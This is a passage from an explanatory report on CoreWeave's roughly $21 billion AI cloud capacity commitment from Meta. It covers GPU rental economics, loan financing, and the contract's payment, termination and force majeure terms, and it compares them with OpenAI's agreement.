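# CoreWeave's $21 billion AI cloud capacity deal with Meta

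## CoreWeave, Meta and the business of renting AI computing

On April 9, 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence, announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had committed about $21 billion for computing capacity through December 2032. This added to an order for up to $14.2 billion that Meta had placed in September 2025. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice filed with the US securities regulator that day, describes Meta's commitment as subject to CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available. CoreWeave therefore has to build a great deal before it can collect the money.

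### What a GPU cloud sells

The main chip in this business is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI models need enormous amounts of that kind of arithmetic, and most of them run on GPUs made by Nvidia. Meta needs many GPUs at once, and CoreWeave rents them out in clusters, where a fast network connects them so that they can work on a single job. The rent also covers storage, cooling, electricity and software that assigns work and detects failing machines before they delay the whole job.

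Customers use a cluster either to train a model or to run one. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. No user is waiting for the result, so the cluster can be almost anywhere with enough power. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests, such as questions typed into a chatbot. Each request is small, but requests arrive all day and users notice delays, so it helps to have some sites near them. Training a particular model eventually ends, while the bill for inference grows with the number of users.

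CoreWeave (2026) presented the April order as capacity for Meta's inference, spread over several locations. The hardware may not differ much from that used for training. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the company's data centers as interchangeable between training and inference, so that customers can shift capacity as their needs change.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs. They are hyperscalers, the few technology companies that build data centers on the largest scale, and their clouds were first built around ordinary processors. According to CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its 2025 share sale, such general-purpose clouds were designed for work like online shops, web hosting and databases. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, mainly rents out GPUs for AI. CoreWeave argues that this specialization lets it install new chips sooner and run them better, though it has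 a commercial interest in saying so. Funding is a more important difference for the Meta deal. Hyperscalers can spend large profits from other businesses on data centers, while a neocloud has to raise most of the money from outsiders.

In its annual report, CoreWeave names hyperscalers as its main competitors and says several of them are also customers.

### How a contract turns into a data center

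CoreWeave sells some computing on a pay-as-you-go basis, but committed contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*. Those contracts typically ran for two to five years, and by the end of 2025 their average length was about five years.

The contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer owes the fee for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. For example, a customer that reserves 1,000 GPUs for $2 million a month still owes $2 million for March if it needs only 600 of them that month. If CoreWeave has switched on only 600, what the customer owes depends on the wording of the contract.

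CoreWeave's "revenue backlog" includes contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Signing a five-year, $5 billion contract adds $5 billion to the backlog, and $4 billion remains after CoreWeave has provided $1 billion of service. Gerut (2025) noted that the backlog combines "remaining performance obligations", a standard accounting measure of contracted work not yet delivered, with further amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will book as revenue later. At the end of 2025, the obligations came to $60.7 billion and the whole backlog to $66.8 billion, so about $6 billion was based on the company's own estimate. CoreWeave earns the revenue later if a data center is delayed and loses it if a contract is canceled.

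Once it has the contract, CoreWeave borrows money, usually through a delayed draw term loan, which lenders agree to in advance and pay out in stages as the equipment arrives. Lenders care at least as much about whether the customer will keep paying as about the chips they could seize. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade borrowers and individual loans by how likely repayment is. The upper range of grades is called investment grade. The lower range is called junk, or "high yield" because lenders want more interest for the extra risk. On a $1 billion loan, two extra percentage points of interest cost $20 million a year.

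Two of CoreWeave's loans show how much its borrowing terms depend on the customer. In March 2026 it arranged an $8.5 billion loan rated A3 by Moody's and A (low) by DBRS, both investment grade. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), described it as the first financing of its kind to be rated investment grade. The customer behind it was Meta, as Bloomberg reported in *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Another loan pays for equipment for two large customers rated below investment grade. CoreWeave announced an interest rate on that loan of 4.50 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. If SOFR were 3.5%, CoreWeave would pay 8%.

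Luke Yang, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, estimated in an interview for *Tens of billions in days* (Estrada, 2026) that the Meta-backed loan cost around 6%. Yang thinks neoclouds carry so much debt that one or two more percentage points of interest across all of it "can completely break the business model".

CoreWeave also needs buildings with electricity. The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) because power is often the hardest part to get. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave ran 43 data centers with more than 850 MW switched on, and it had contracts for about 3,100 MW in total. It leases nearly all of these sites, often for many years and for a fixed capacity, so it owes rent even if a customer leaves. For some new sites, it expects to sign long-term power contracts before it has found a customer. It also depends on its landlords to finish on time, and in November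 2025 it announced delays at data centers that an outside developer was building for it.

CoreWeave then buys the chips. Spending on things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment, is called capital expenditure. If CoreWeave pays $60 million for servers and expects them to last six years, it spends the cash at once, but its accounts show a yearly cost of $10 million, called depreciation, for six years. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) put the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $37 billion to $39 billion, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

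Only when the machines are running does the customer start to pay, and the fees go out again quickly. The annual report makes it possible to follow an average dollar of revenue through 2025:

| Where a dollar of 2025 revenue went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Running the data centers (rent, power, staff) | 28 |
| Depreciation of servers and networking equipment | about 45 |
| Other technology and infrastructure costs | about 12 |
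| Sales, marketing and administration | about 16 |
| Interest, net | 24 |

These costs add up to about $1.25 for every dollar of revenue. Small gains and a tax credit reduced CoreWeave's loss for the year to about 23 cents per dollar. Interest accounts for almost the whole loss, since the company roughly broke even before paying it. But a company that more than doubles in a year is paying for staff and sites that have hardly begun to bring in revenue, so this average is weak evidence of whether a single contract makes money once it is fully running.

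CoreWeave's profit also depends on what the chips are worth after the contract ends. By then the fees should have repaid the loan, and CoreWeave will still own the chips. If it can rent them out again at a decent price, that income will be mostly profit, but if newer chips have made them nearly worthless, any profit will have to come from the original contract. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said on an August 2026 earnings call that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, though chips were in short supply at the time. Most of the equipment for Meta's April order will become available to rent again around 2032, and nobody knows what a GPU from 2027 will be worth then.

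### From cryptocurrency to Microsoft

Intrator and a few partners started the company in New Jersey in September 2017, under the name Atlantic Crypto. They used Nvidia GPUs to mine Ethereum, earning the cryptocurrency by doing calculations for its network. The same chips could do other work, including AI, and in 2020 the company launched a cloud service to rent them out. As demand for AI took off, the company's revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. It had 10 data centers at the end of 2023 and 43 at the end of 2025.

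CoreWeave listed its shares on Nasdaq in late March 2025. The offering of 37.5 million shares at $40 each totaled $1.5 billion. Intrator and two other founders kept about 80% of the votes through a class of shares with ten votes each.

Investors worried that CoreWeave depended on too few customers. On the day the company filed for the listing, Garfinkle (2025) pointed out that two customers had supplied 77% of its revenue the year before. Microsoft was the biggest, and for a while the dependence grew. By the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft accounted for 71% of revenue, according to *Meta Inks $14.2B AI Infrastructure Deal With CoreWeave* (Crouse, 2025). "We got dinged because of our customer concentration," Intrator told Bloomberg at the time, and he presented the Meta order as part of the solution. CoreWeave had received a $6.5 billion order from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a few days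 earlier.

CoreWeave's diversification appears first in its backlog. In his letter to shareholders for 2025, Intrator wrote that no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, compared with 85% at the start of the year. Revenue takes longer to change because new customers pay only once their machines are on, and Microsoft still provided about 67% of 2025 revenue. The April 2026 order brought Meta's contracts with CoreWeave to about $35 billion, so some of the company's reliance on Microsoft has been replaced by reliance on Meta.

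### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and customer

Every GPU CoreWeave was using at the end of 2025 came from Nvidia, partly because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips. The company buys components order by order, with no long-term agreement that guarantees supply, and it has no control over how long suppliers take to deliver.

Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, and has since before the company went public. Garfinkle already described CoreWeave as backed by Nvidia when it filed for its stock market listing in March 2025.

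The third and least usual connection is Nvidia's September 2025 agreement to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to anyone else. The order has an initial value of $6.3 billion and runs until April 13, 2032, according to Converge Digest. Like Meta's orders, the agreement is conditional, and Verdict noted that CoreWeave must first deliver the capacity and meet standards for keeping it available. Nvidia said the agreement guarantees that computing capacity will be in place when needed, given how long data centers take to build, Bloomberg reported in *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

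Nvidia's $6.3 billion order can also be seen as self-interested. Nvidia gains whenever CoreWeave buys more chips, and CoreWeave can borrow for chips more easily if someone has promised to rent any unsold capacity. Nvidia is therefore using its own money to support demand for its own product at a company it partly owns, which is a fair reason to discount the order as evidence of what independent customers want. But the order is less than a tenth of CoreWeave's backlog at the end of 2025, and it doesn't cover the capacity Meta has reserved, which CoreWeave has already sold.

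### Meta as a customer

Meta makes nearly all of its money from advertising. AI models choose which advertisements its users see and which posts and videos appear in their feeds. Doing this for billions of users takes a very large amount of inference every day. Meta also trains general-purpose AI models and offers them to the public as assistants. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026) described the company as trying to catch up with the makers of more powerful models.

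Meta is a hyperscaler by the size of its data centers, many of which it builds itself. But unlike Microsoft and Amazon, it had no cloud business when it signed with CoreWeave. Microsoft can rent spare GPUs to outside customers through its existing sales operation. Meta had no such outlet in the spring of 2026, and a take-or-pay contract makes that matter more, because the customer owes the fee even if the machines sit idle. Meta's best protection was its own demand for computing, since ranking videos and choosing advertisements could use some of the capacity that its AI researchers did not need.

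Meta already had a general contract with CoreWeave, signed in December 2023, and both of the large orders are additions to it.

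## What Meta and CoreWeave signed

The December 2023 contract is a master services agreement (MSA). It sets general rules for any computing Meta might later buy from CoreWeave, but does not commit Meta to any particular purchase. Meta makes each large purchase through a separate order form, which fixes the capacity, price and dates. Michael Intrator signed the MSA for CoreWeave on December 8, and Kevin Salvadori, a Meta vice president for infrastructure supply chain and engineering, signed two days later.

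CoreWeave has since announced two large orders from Meta. The second announcement also covered an option that Meta had held since the first order.

| Signed | Document | What it covers | Amount | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | MSA | General rules | None | The last order ends |
| September 25, 2025 | Order form | Capacity using Nvidia GB300 systems | Up to about $14.2 billion | December 14, 2031 |
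| September 25, 2025 | Option in the same order form, since exercised | Additional capacity | Part of the $21 billion | April 10, 2032 |
| March 31, 2026 | Order form | New capacity | The rest of the $21 billion | December 20, 2032 |

### The general contract and the first order

Only the *Master Services Agreement* is public. CoreWeave attached it to a securities filing in September 2025, after removing details such as the number of days each side has to correct a serious breach. Under the agreement, a customer that reserves capacity gets exclusive use of a set amount and type of equipment, which CoreWeave continues to own. Meta is therefore buying a service and will have no claim to the chips when an order ends.

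If an order form and the MSA conflict, the order form takes precedence, so the two companies may have replaced some of the MSA's rules in documents that outsiders can't read. The MSA classes the terms and prices in every order form as CoreWeave's confidential information, so Meta has to keep them secret. CoreWeave agreed not to issue press releases about Meta, so it presumably got Meta's permission for the one it published in April 2026.

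On September 25, 2025, Meta ordered up to about $14.2 billion of computing through December 14, 2031. Intrator told Bloomberg that the order would give Meta access to GB300 systems, Nvidia's latest at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta strikes expanded $14.2B AI infrastructure deal with CoreWeave* (2025). The order form also gave Meta an option to expand its purchase into 2032.

CoreWeave's filing describes an option for additional capacity, with an end date of April 10, 2032. This let Meta add more machines while the first ones were still running. SiliconANGLE had earlier described the option as a right to extend the whole deal by a year, to December 14, 2032. That would have let Meta keep the same machines for another year, when they would be about six years old.

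### The two parts of the $21 billion

Meta and CoreWeave signed the next order form on March 31, 2026, the same day CoreWeave announced its $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta contracts. They made the order public nine days later. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta "initially committed to pay the Company approximately $21 billion". That amount covers the new capacity, through December 20, 2032, and the exercise of an option for additional capacity under "a previous order form", through April 10, 2032.

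CoreWeave did not name the previous order form. In comments below CoreWeave's press release, the trade site StorageNewsletter identified it as the September 2025 form. This is consistent with the option to expand into 2032 that Meta obtained then.

Several news reports missed the option and treated the whole amount as a single new purchase, including Reuters' *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal* (2026) and The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). Both were right that the money comes on top of the earlier $14.2 billion. The mistake is understandable because CoreWeave's press release gave one amount and one end date, left out the option and referred readers to the securities filing for details.

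The companies agreed on the option in 2025, so the announcement is limited evidence of Meta's view of CoreWeave in 2026. Using the option is still evidence that Meta wanted more computing, because Meta could have let it lapse. But if the companies also fixed the price in 2025, and the market price rose afterward, Meta may have used the option partly because it was cheap. The price is not public, so it is hard to say how much this mattered.

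CoreWeave has not disclosed how the $21 billion divides between the two parts, and there is only one weak clue. Before the companies signed the new order form, Bloomberg reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed the $8.5 billion loan. That $19 billion is about $5 billion more than the September order. If the difference was the option, the new capacity would account for roughly $16 billion of the $21 billion. But the $19 billion could have included smaller unannounced orders, or part of the new order while the companies were still negotiating it, so I would not rely on the $5 billion figure for anything important.

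### The conditions attached to the money

"Approximately" is the least important qualifier in CoreWeave's filing, but if CoreWeave rounded to the nearest billion, the actual figure could be anywhere from $20.5 billion to $21.5 billion.

The words "initially committed" leave room for the amount to change, but they do not by themselves give Meta a right to reduce it. CoreWeave said in the same filing that the two companies can amend Meta's orders if both agree. Meta could add capacity later, or the companies could agree to a smaller order.

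The commitment is also "subject to" termination and to CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available. Either company can end the MSA, and every order under it, for cause. CoreWeave could deliver a cluster on time and still fall short on availability if the machines kept breaking down.

These last two conditions put much of the risk on CoreWeave. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's filed contracts, concluded that Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. Take-or-pay does not protect CoreWeave if a data center opens late. The exact delivery dates and standards are probably in the order forms, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they will be to meet.

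### How the total reaches $35.2 billion

Adding the September order to the April announcement gives the usual figure for Meta's total commitment:

$14.2 billion + $21 billion = $35.2 billion

The $21 billion does not overlap with the $14.2 billion from the September order form. That form included the option, but the $14.2 billion covered capacity through 2031 before any use of it. In April, CoreWeave put its Meta contracts at $35 billion, Bloomberg reported, which is roughly the sum of the two amounts.

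The $35.2 billion total is approximate because it adds a September order worth "up to" $14.2 billion to an April commitment of about $21 billion with no stated maximum. It also combines the contracts' original values, so it does not show how much Meta still owes after the payments it has made.

### What Meta would pay each year

CoreWeave's filing and press release give no start date for the $21 billion. Estrada reported that the deal runs from 2027 to 2032, and The Next Web gave the same period. If Meta pays over those six calendar years, the average is simple to work out:

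$21 billion ÷ 6 years = $3.5 billion a year

The September order, spread evenly over about six years, would add around $2.4 billion a year. Meta would then pay CoreWeave nearly $6 billion a year from 2027 through 2031, more than CoreWeave's total 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion.

Actual payments are unlikely to be this even. CoreWeave has to switch on the capacity in stages, so Meta will probably pay less at the beginning. If Meta paid $1 billion in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028, for example, it would pay the other $17 billion over the last four years, an average of $4.25 billion a year. Payments should also drop during 2032, because the option capacity ends on April 10 and the rest on December 20.

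An unexpected delay, unlike a planned slow start, could reduce CoreWeave's total revenue from the deal. For example, if the full capacity cost $4.2 billion a year and CoreWeave were due to provide it for the five years up to the end of 2032, Meta would pay $21 billion. If CoreWeave finished six months late and the end date stayed the same, Meta would receive only four and a half years of service and pay $18.9 billion, so CoreWeave would permanently lose $2.1 billion of revenue. If the order form extended the end date by six months, CoreWeave would get that money later instead. The filing gives fixed end dates, so a permanent loss seems more likely to me, but an order form could contain an exception.

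### What is public and what is not

CoreWeave disclosed the amount, end dates and conditions of the April commitment in the part of its 8-K that counts as legally "filed". The planned use and the type of chips appear only in the press release, which CoreWeave attached separately and said was not "filed" for the purposes of a section of US securities law that imposes liability for misleading statements. CoreWeave has therefore accepted less legal responsibility for those two details, though that is no reason to think they are wrong.

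| Detail | What is known | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $21 billion | Securities filing |
| End dates | April 10 and December 20, 2032 | Securities filing |
| Start of the period | 2027 | News reports |
| Use | Inference | Press release |
| Locations | Several, without names | Press release |
| Chips | Some early systems from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation | Press release |
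| Split between new order and option | Not public | |
| Price per GPU and number of GPUs | Not public | |
| Delivery date for each site | Not public | |
| Payments in advance | Not public | |

CoreWeave could use advance payments from Meta to help pay for construction. The MSA has rules for refunding prepaid fees, so the companies must have considered such payments. It is unknown whether Meta has paid anything early under these orders.

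CoreWeave's general prices in late 2026 were $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt on four- and five-year contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At those prices, Meta's $3.5 billion a year would pay for roughly 140 to 175 megawatts of computing capacity, or about a sixth to a fifth of the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave had switched on at the end of 2025. Meta agreed to its price earlier and may have received a discount for such a large order, which would give it more capacity for the same money.

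As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a third large order from Meta or of an amendment to the first two. The confidentiality rules could have kept small changes private, but a change large enough to affect CoreWeave's results would probably have appeared in its securities filings.

CoreWeave was still buying equipment for Meta at that point. A Chinese news report of December 4, 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), described a new $4.35 billion loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for a data center in Dalton, Georgia. CoreWeave secured the loan with chips it is deploying for a Meta contract. The report does not identify which Meta order the chips are for. If it is the March 2026 order, CoreWeave had yet to buy some of the chips for it less than a month before 2027, when the reported payment period begins.

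## When Meta must pay and when it can leave

If chips for Meta arrive late, the MSA is the starting point for working out what Meta owes in the meantime and whether it can end the contract. The MSA is fairly clear about who pays whom after the contract ends. It is much less clear about how badly CoreWeave has to perform before Meta can end it, because CoreWeave redacted most of the time limits and the public copy leaves out the service standards.

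All of these rules are defaults that Meta's unpublished order forms may override. The changes could be extensive, because parts of the MSA read like a standard form for ordinary cloud customers. One clause, for example, requires Meta to promptly update details such as its credit card number when they change. The companies also signed the MSA when CoreWeave was far smaller, and they had good reason to write more careful terms by the time they agreed on an order for up to $14.2 billion.

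### What Meta has to pay for

Meta's large orders are for reserved capacity, which the MSA calls "reserved instances". The order form sets the fees and when they are due. If it doesn't set a deadline for paying an invoice, Meta must pay within a fixed number of days after receiving a "correct and valid" one. CoreWeave blacked out the number of days.

Meta may not withhold any of what it owes CoreWeave or subtract money that CoreWeave owes it. Suppose CoreWeave owes Meta a $5 million refund in a month when Meta's bill is $50 million. Meta has to pay the full $50 million and collect the refund separately. The payment rules allow deductions only for taxes that Meta is legally required to withhold. Requiring full payment helps CoreWeave borrow, since a disagreement over an old bill shouldn't interrupt the fees it uses to repay lenders.

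If Meta pays late, CoreWeave can cut off its access after giving written notice. If Meta misses a certain number of payments within a certain period, CoreWeave can end the MSA and every order under it without giving Meta another chance to catch up. The public copy also omits the number of missed payments and the length of the period.

CoreWeave describes its contracts as "take-or-pay", though the phrase does not appear in the MSA's main text. The description is fair when Meta leaves working machines idle, because nothing in the MSA lowers the fee for that reason. But the fee is for a service, so CoreWeave can't charge for a cluster it hasn't finished. Meta's $21 billion is therefore subject to delivery and availability conditions, and CoreWeave attached the same conditions to its whole revenue backlog when it reported its 2025 results.

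The bill for a partly finished cluster depends on the order form. Suppose CoreWeave has switched on only 600 of the 1,000 GPUs that the earlier customer reserved for $2 million a month. If the order form charges for each working GPU, the customer would owe $1.2 million for the month. If billing starts only when the whole cluster is ready, the customer would owe nothing yet, which would suit a customer whose job needs all 1,000 GPUs at once.

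After delivery, CoreWeave must meet the service levels set out in Exhibit H, but the public copy of the MSA gives only that exhibit's title. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a May 2026 investment essay that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt, mistakenly describes the exhibit as filed and redacted. The essay also quotes Morningstar DBRS, one of the agencies that rated CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan. According to DBRS, the customer behind that loan, reportedly Meta, pays less when availability falls below certain thresholds. DBRS considered those thresholds "highly achievable" and thought CoreWeave had a reasonable allowance for downtime before the deductions began. If a cluster were unreliable, CoreWeave would therefore probably lose part of its fee well before it lost the contract.

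The MSA allows some downtime without penalty. CoreWeave can use a 48-hour window each quarter for planned maintenance, or 192 hours a year, about 2% of the time. It can also interrupt the service for shorter planned work and for emergencies, and it is not liable for any damages these interruptions cause.

Even when CoreWeave breaks the contract, Meta can recover little. The MSA generally stops either company from claiming lost profits or the cost of buying a replacement, and a redacted cap limits most other claims. If a late cluster forced Meta to rent GPUs elsewhere for an extra $30 million, Meta would normally have to bear that extra cost. If the service doesn't perform as CoreWeave's technical documents describe, Meta's only remedies are to end the contract and collect the resulting refund. The right to leave therefore matters more to Meta than it would if the contract allowed generous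 damages.

### How the contract can end

Meta's MSA lasts until the final order form ends and, unlike many contracts, doesn't let the customer cancel "for convenience", meaning without giving a reason. So Meta can't leave just because its plans change, it finds a lower price or it prefers a newer chip.

Either company can end the MSA if the other commits a material breach and doesn't correct it within a blacked-out number of days after written notice. The MSA has no general definition of "material". A one-day delay surely wouldn't qualify and a cluster that never opened surely would, but anything in between depends on the order form or on a court applying New York law.

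Either company can also leave if the other enters bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. That right may be hard to enforce, because US bankruptcy law generally prevents a company from canceling a continuing contract merely because the other side has filed for bankruptcy.

Meta can also leave if one of its direct competitors takes control of CoreWeave or buys substantially all of its assets. Google, which competes with Meta for advertising, would presumably count. CoreWeave's founders held about 80% of the votes after the 2025 share sale, so a buyer would probably need their support. The MSA doesn't make clear what either company would owe if Meta left for this reason, because its rules on refunds and remaining fees refer only to terminations under a different section.

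CoreWeave is not liable for delays caused by events outside its reasonable control (force majeure), but Meta may leave if such a delay lasts long enough. The MSA's examples of these events include floods, strikes, acts of government and regional power shortages. It is less clear whether a builder's slow progress would count. CoreWeave could argue that it doesn't control the builder, and Meta could reply that CoreWeave chose the site and took on the risk.

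CoreWeave can also end an order when Meta is not at fault. If someone claims that the service infringes a patent or other intellectual property, CoreWeave may change the service, get a license, or end the affected order on 30 days' notice and refund the unused prepaid fees.

The amounts at stake depend on who ends the contract and why. Suppose Meta reserves a cluster for 60 months at $10 million a month, a total of $600 million. It prepays $120 million, which CoreWeave credits at $2 million a month, and pays the other $8 million each month. If the contract ends after 24 months, $72 million of the prepayment is unused, and the fees for the remaining 36 months come to $360 million. If CoreWeave ends the contract, assume it then sells the servers for $150 million.

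| How the contract ends | Prepaid fees | Fees for the rest of the term | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ends it for cause | CoreWeave refunds the unused share | Meta owes nothing | Meta receives $72 million |
| CoreWeave ends it for cause | CoreWeave counts them toward Meta's debt | Meta owes all of them, less what CoreWeave earns by reselling the servers | Meta pays $138 million |
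| Meta leaves after a long force majeure event | CoreWeave refunds "all pre-paid fees" | Meta owes nothing | Meta receives $72 million or $120 million |

The $138 million is the $360 million minus the unused prepayment and the $150 million from the sale. CoreWeave would collect $600 million in total, as much as if the contract had run to the end. It would save the cost of running the cluster for three years but would no longer have the servers.

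CoreWeave has the right to resell the servers, but the MSA doesn't require it to try. If it sold nothing, Meta would owe $288 million. The deduction covers revenue from "transfers or sales", and the companies could disagree about whether that includes rent from a new customer.

Meta and CoreWeave could also disagree about the liability cap. It doesn't apply to fees Meta owes under the payment section, but Meta's duty to pay for the rest of the term is in the termination section, so Meta could argue that the cap limits that payment. CoreWeave would answer that these are the same fees, only due sooner, which seems the more natural reading.

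The two figures for force majeure come from imprecise wording. A literal reading would refund all prepaid fees, including the $48 million that had already paid for two years of service. A court might well limit the refund to the unused $72 million.

Force majeure is also an exception to the principle that Meta pays only for what it receives. Meta is excused from paying for missing service once the event has lasted for a set period, the length of which is blacked out. During a shorter interruption, Meta may have to pay for machines it can't use.

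If Meta terminates for force majeure, it ends the whole agreement, and termination for cause also extends to every order form. Unless an order form allows narrower termination, Meta might have to give up all its working clusters to get out of a late one. With about $35 billion of orders under the same MSA, Meta would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

In negotiations over the construction delays of November 2025, a CoreWeave customer agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later end date. CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract, Gerut reported, although it lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. This makes it less likely that CoreWeave would permanently lose revenue whenever it missed a delivery date, although Meta might be less accommodating, and the April 2026 filing gives fixed end dates for Meta's capacity.

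### Transferring the contract and renting out the machines

Neither company can transfer its side of the contract without the other's consent, and neither may refuse unreasonably. The MSA treats a refusal by Meta as unreasonable if CoreWeave wants to transfer the contract to an affiliate to finance an order and the affiliate has passed Meta's checks on new suppliers.

This clause lets CoreWeave put an order into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that holds assets and contracts and borrows against them. Meta's fees then go to the SPV, whose lenders add their own protections in case of a breach. Without the clause, CoreWeave would need Meta's cooperation each time it arranged such a loan, and Meta could ask for a concession, such as a lower price. Meta still decides whether the SPV passes its supplier checks, so it has some control over whom it deals with.

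The MSA is much stricter about letting outsiders use the machines. Meta may use the service only for its own business operations, and it may not rent out, lease or distribute it without CoreWeave's written approval. Here the MSA does not require CoreWeave to be reasonable about giving approval, so Meta may be unable to sublet GPUs it no longer wants.

The restriction keeps CoreWeave from having to compete against its own machines. If Meta were paying $10 million a month for a cluster it didn't need, it would be better off renting the cluster out for $6 million than leaving it idle. CoreWeave would then have to match that price or lose the business.

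The scope of the restriction matters more now that Meta plans to sell computing itself. Renting a CoreWeave cluster directly to another company would clearly require approval. Charging outsiders to use a Meta AI model that runs on the cluster might not, because Meta could describe that as part of its own business. Meta may also be able to avoid the restriction by moving its own inference onto CoreWeave's machines and selling the capacity this frees in its own data centers. Nothing in the MSA appears to prevent that, though it works only if the same jobs can run in both places.

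### How OpenAI's terms differ

CoreWeave has also filed its master agreement with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, about 17 months after the Meta agreement. Like the Meta agreement, it gives order forms precedence over the master agreement and forbids the customer to withhold or offset fees, but several other terms differ.

| Subject | Meta's agreement | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving after a force majeure event | After a blacked-out period; ends the whole agreement | After 30 days; ends only the affected order |
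| Fees during a force majeure event | Stop after a blacked-out period | Stop at once for the missing service |
| Reselling servers after the customer's breach | CoreWeave may resell them | CoreWeave must use its best efforts |
| Intellectual property claims | CoreWeave may end the order | CoreWeave has no such right |
| Using the machines to serve the customer's own customers | Not mentioned | Allowed |
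| Trouble paying | No duty to warn | OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay within four months |

Most of these differences favor OpenAI. It can leave one failed site and keep the others, and it doesn't pay during a force majeure event, even a short one. CoreWeave can cut off OpenAI's access only over fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith. OpenAI also has clear permission to serve its own customers, which it needs because it sells access to its models.

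The duty to warn favors CoreWeave and probably reflects OpenAI's finances. OpenAI depends on outside investors to cover its losses, while Meta makes large profits from advertising.

A full comparison is impossible because CoreWeave redacted what OpenAI would owe if it stopped paying. OpenAI's agreement also has no general refund rule if OpenAI leaves because CoreWeave breached the contract. A clause next to the termination rules reads only "intentionally omitted", so the companies may have covered refunds in the order forms.

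OpenAI's terms are still a useful guide to what CoreWeave would accept from a large customer in 2025. Meta placed its first large order about four months later and may have asked for similar improvements in its order form.

### Does Meta hold the options?

In November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors argued that CoreWeave's contracts give customers the options and CoreWeave the obligations. It described four ways a contract can stop supporting the loan tied to it: CoreWeave delivers late, one side breaches the contract, the companies amend it, or it expires.

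The MSA largely supports this view when CoreWeave is late. Meta can wait, leave after enough time has passed, or offer to stay on better terms, while CoreWeave still owes rent and interest. Cape Fear Advisors adds that by the time CoreWeave owes a refund, it has usually spent much of the prepaid money on construction. A customer may have trouble getting that money back, so its real leverage is the payments it has yet to make.

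A similar dispute may be developing over a data center campus in New Mexico. In September 2026, the cloud company Oracle sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle wanted to defer its payments if the campus wasn't ready in 2028. It also said that such notices don't by themselves establish that a project is late.

But most of Meta's rights are weaker than options. The owner of an option can use it whenever that is profitable, while Meta can use most of these rights only if CoreWeave fails or an outside event interrupts the service. In the invented example, if the market price of the cluster dropped from $10 million to $6 million a month after two years, renting elsewhere for the remaining 36 months would save Meta $144 million. Meta would still have no right to leave as long as CoreWeave kept the cluster running properly.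 If Meta stopped paying, CoreWeave could demand the remaining fees.

If CoreWeave had serious problems just as prices fell, Meta could leave and save the $144 million, or threaten to leave to get a discount. CoreWeave has no such option when prices rise. If the cluster became worth $14 million a month, Meta would keep paying $10 million, and CoreWeave couldn't remove a customer that was paying on time. Meta therefore has an advantage, but CoreWeave can prevent Meta from using most of it by delivering on time and running the machines well.

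Amendments and expiry support the argument less strongly. An amendment needs CoreWeave's signature, as Cape Fear Advisors acknowledges, so Meta can get one only by offering something or by having other leverage. When an order expires, both companies are free, and CoreWeave can look for a better-paying customer. But CoreWeave carries the risk of not finding one, because its building leases last longer than its contracts (12 to 15 years, by an estimate Cape Fear Advisors cites).

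Cape Fear Advisors also acknowledges that CoreWeave can keep prepaid fees to cover what a customer owes after a breach, and that CoreWeave has disclosed no refunds or terminations. It notes that CoreWeave reclassified $1.9 billion of prepaid money in the third quarter of 2026 "as contracts became cancellable", but it does not link that money to Meta.

Meta's bargaining power depends heavily on how long CoreWeave has to correct a breach. That length is blacked out, but if it is 30 days, Meta could threaten to leave over an ordinary construction delay, whereas 180 days would give CoreWeave time to finish many late sites before Meta could act.

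## The chips and data centers behind the contract

A lot can go wrong before a cluster is ready to use, and Meta has rights if CoreWeave delivers late.

### From building to working cluster

CoreWeave usually leases a "powered shell", a finished building with an electricity supply but no computers. The landlord needs land, permits and a grid connection, and the connection alone can take years if the local utility has to build a new substation or power line. Workers then install electrical equipment and pipes for liquid cooling, because a rack of AI chips gives off more heat than fans can remove.

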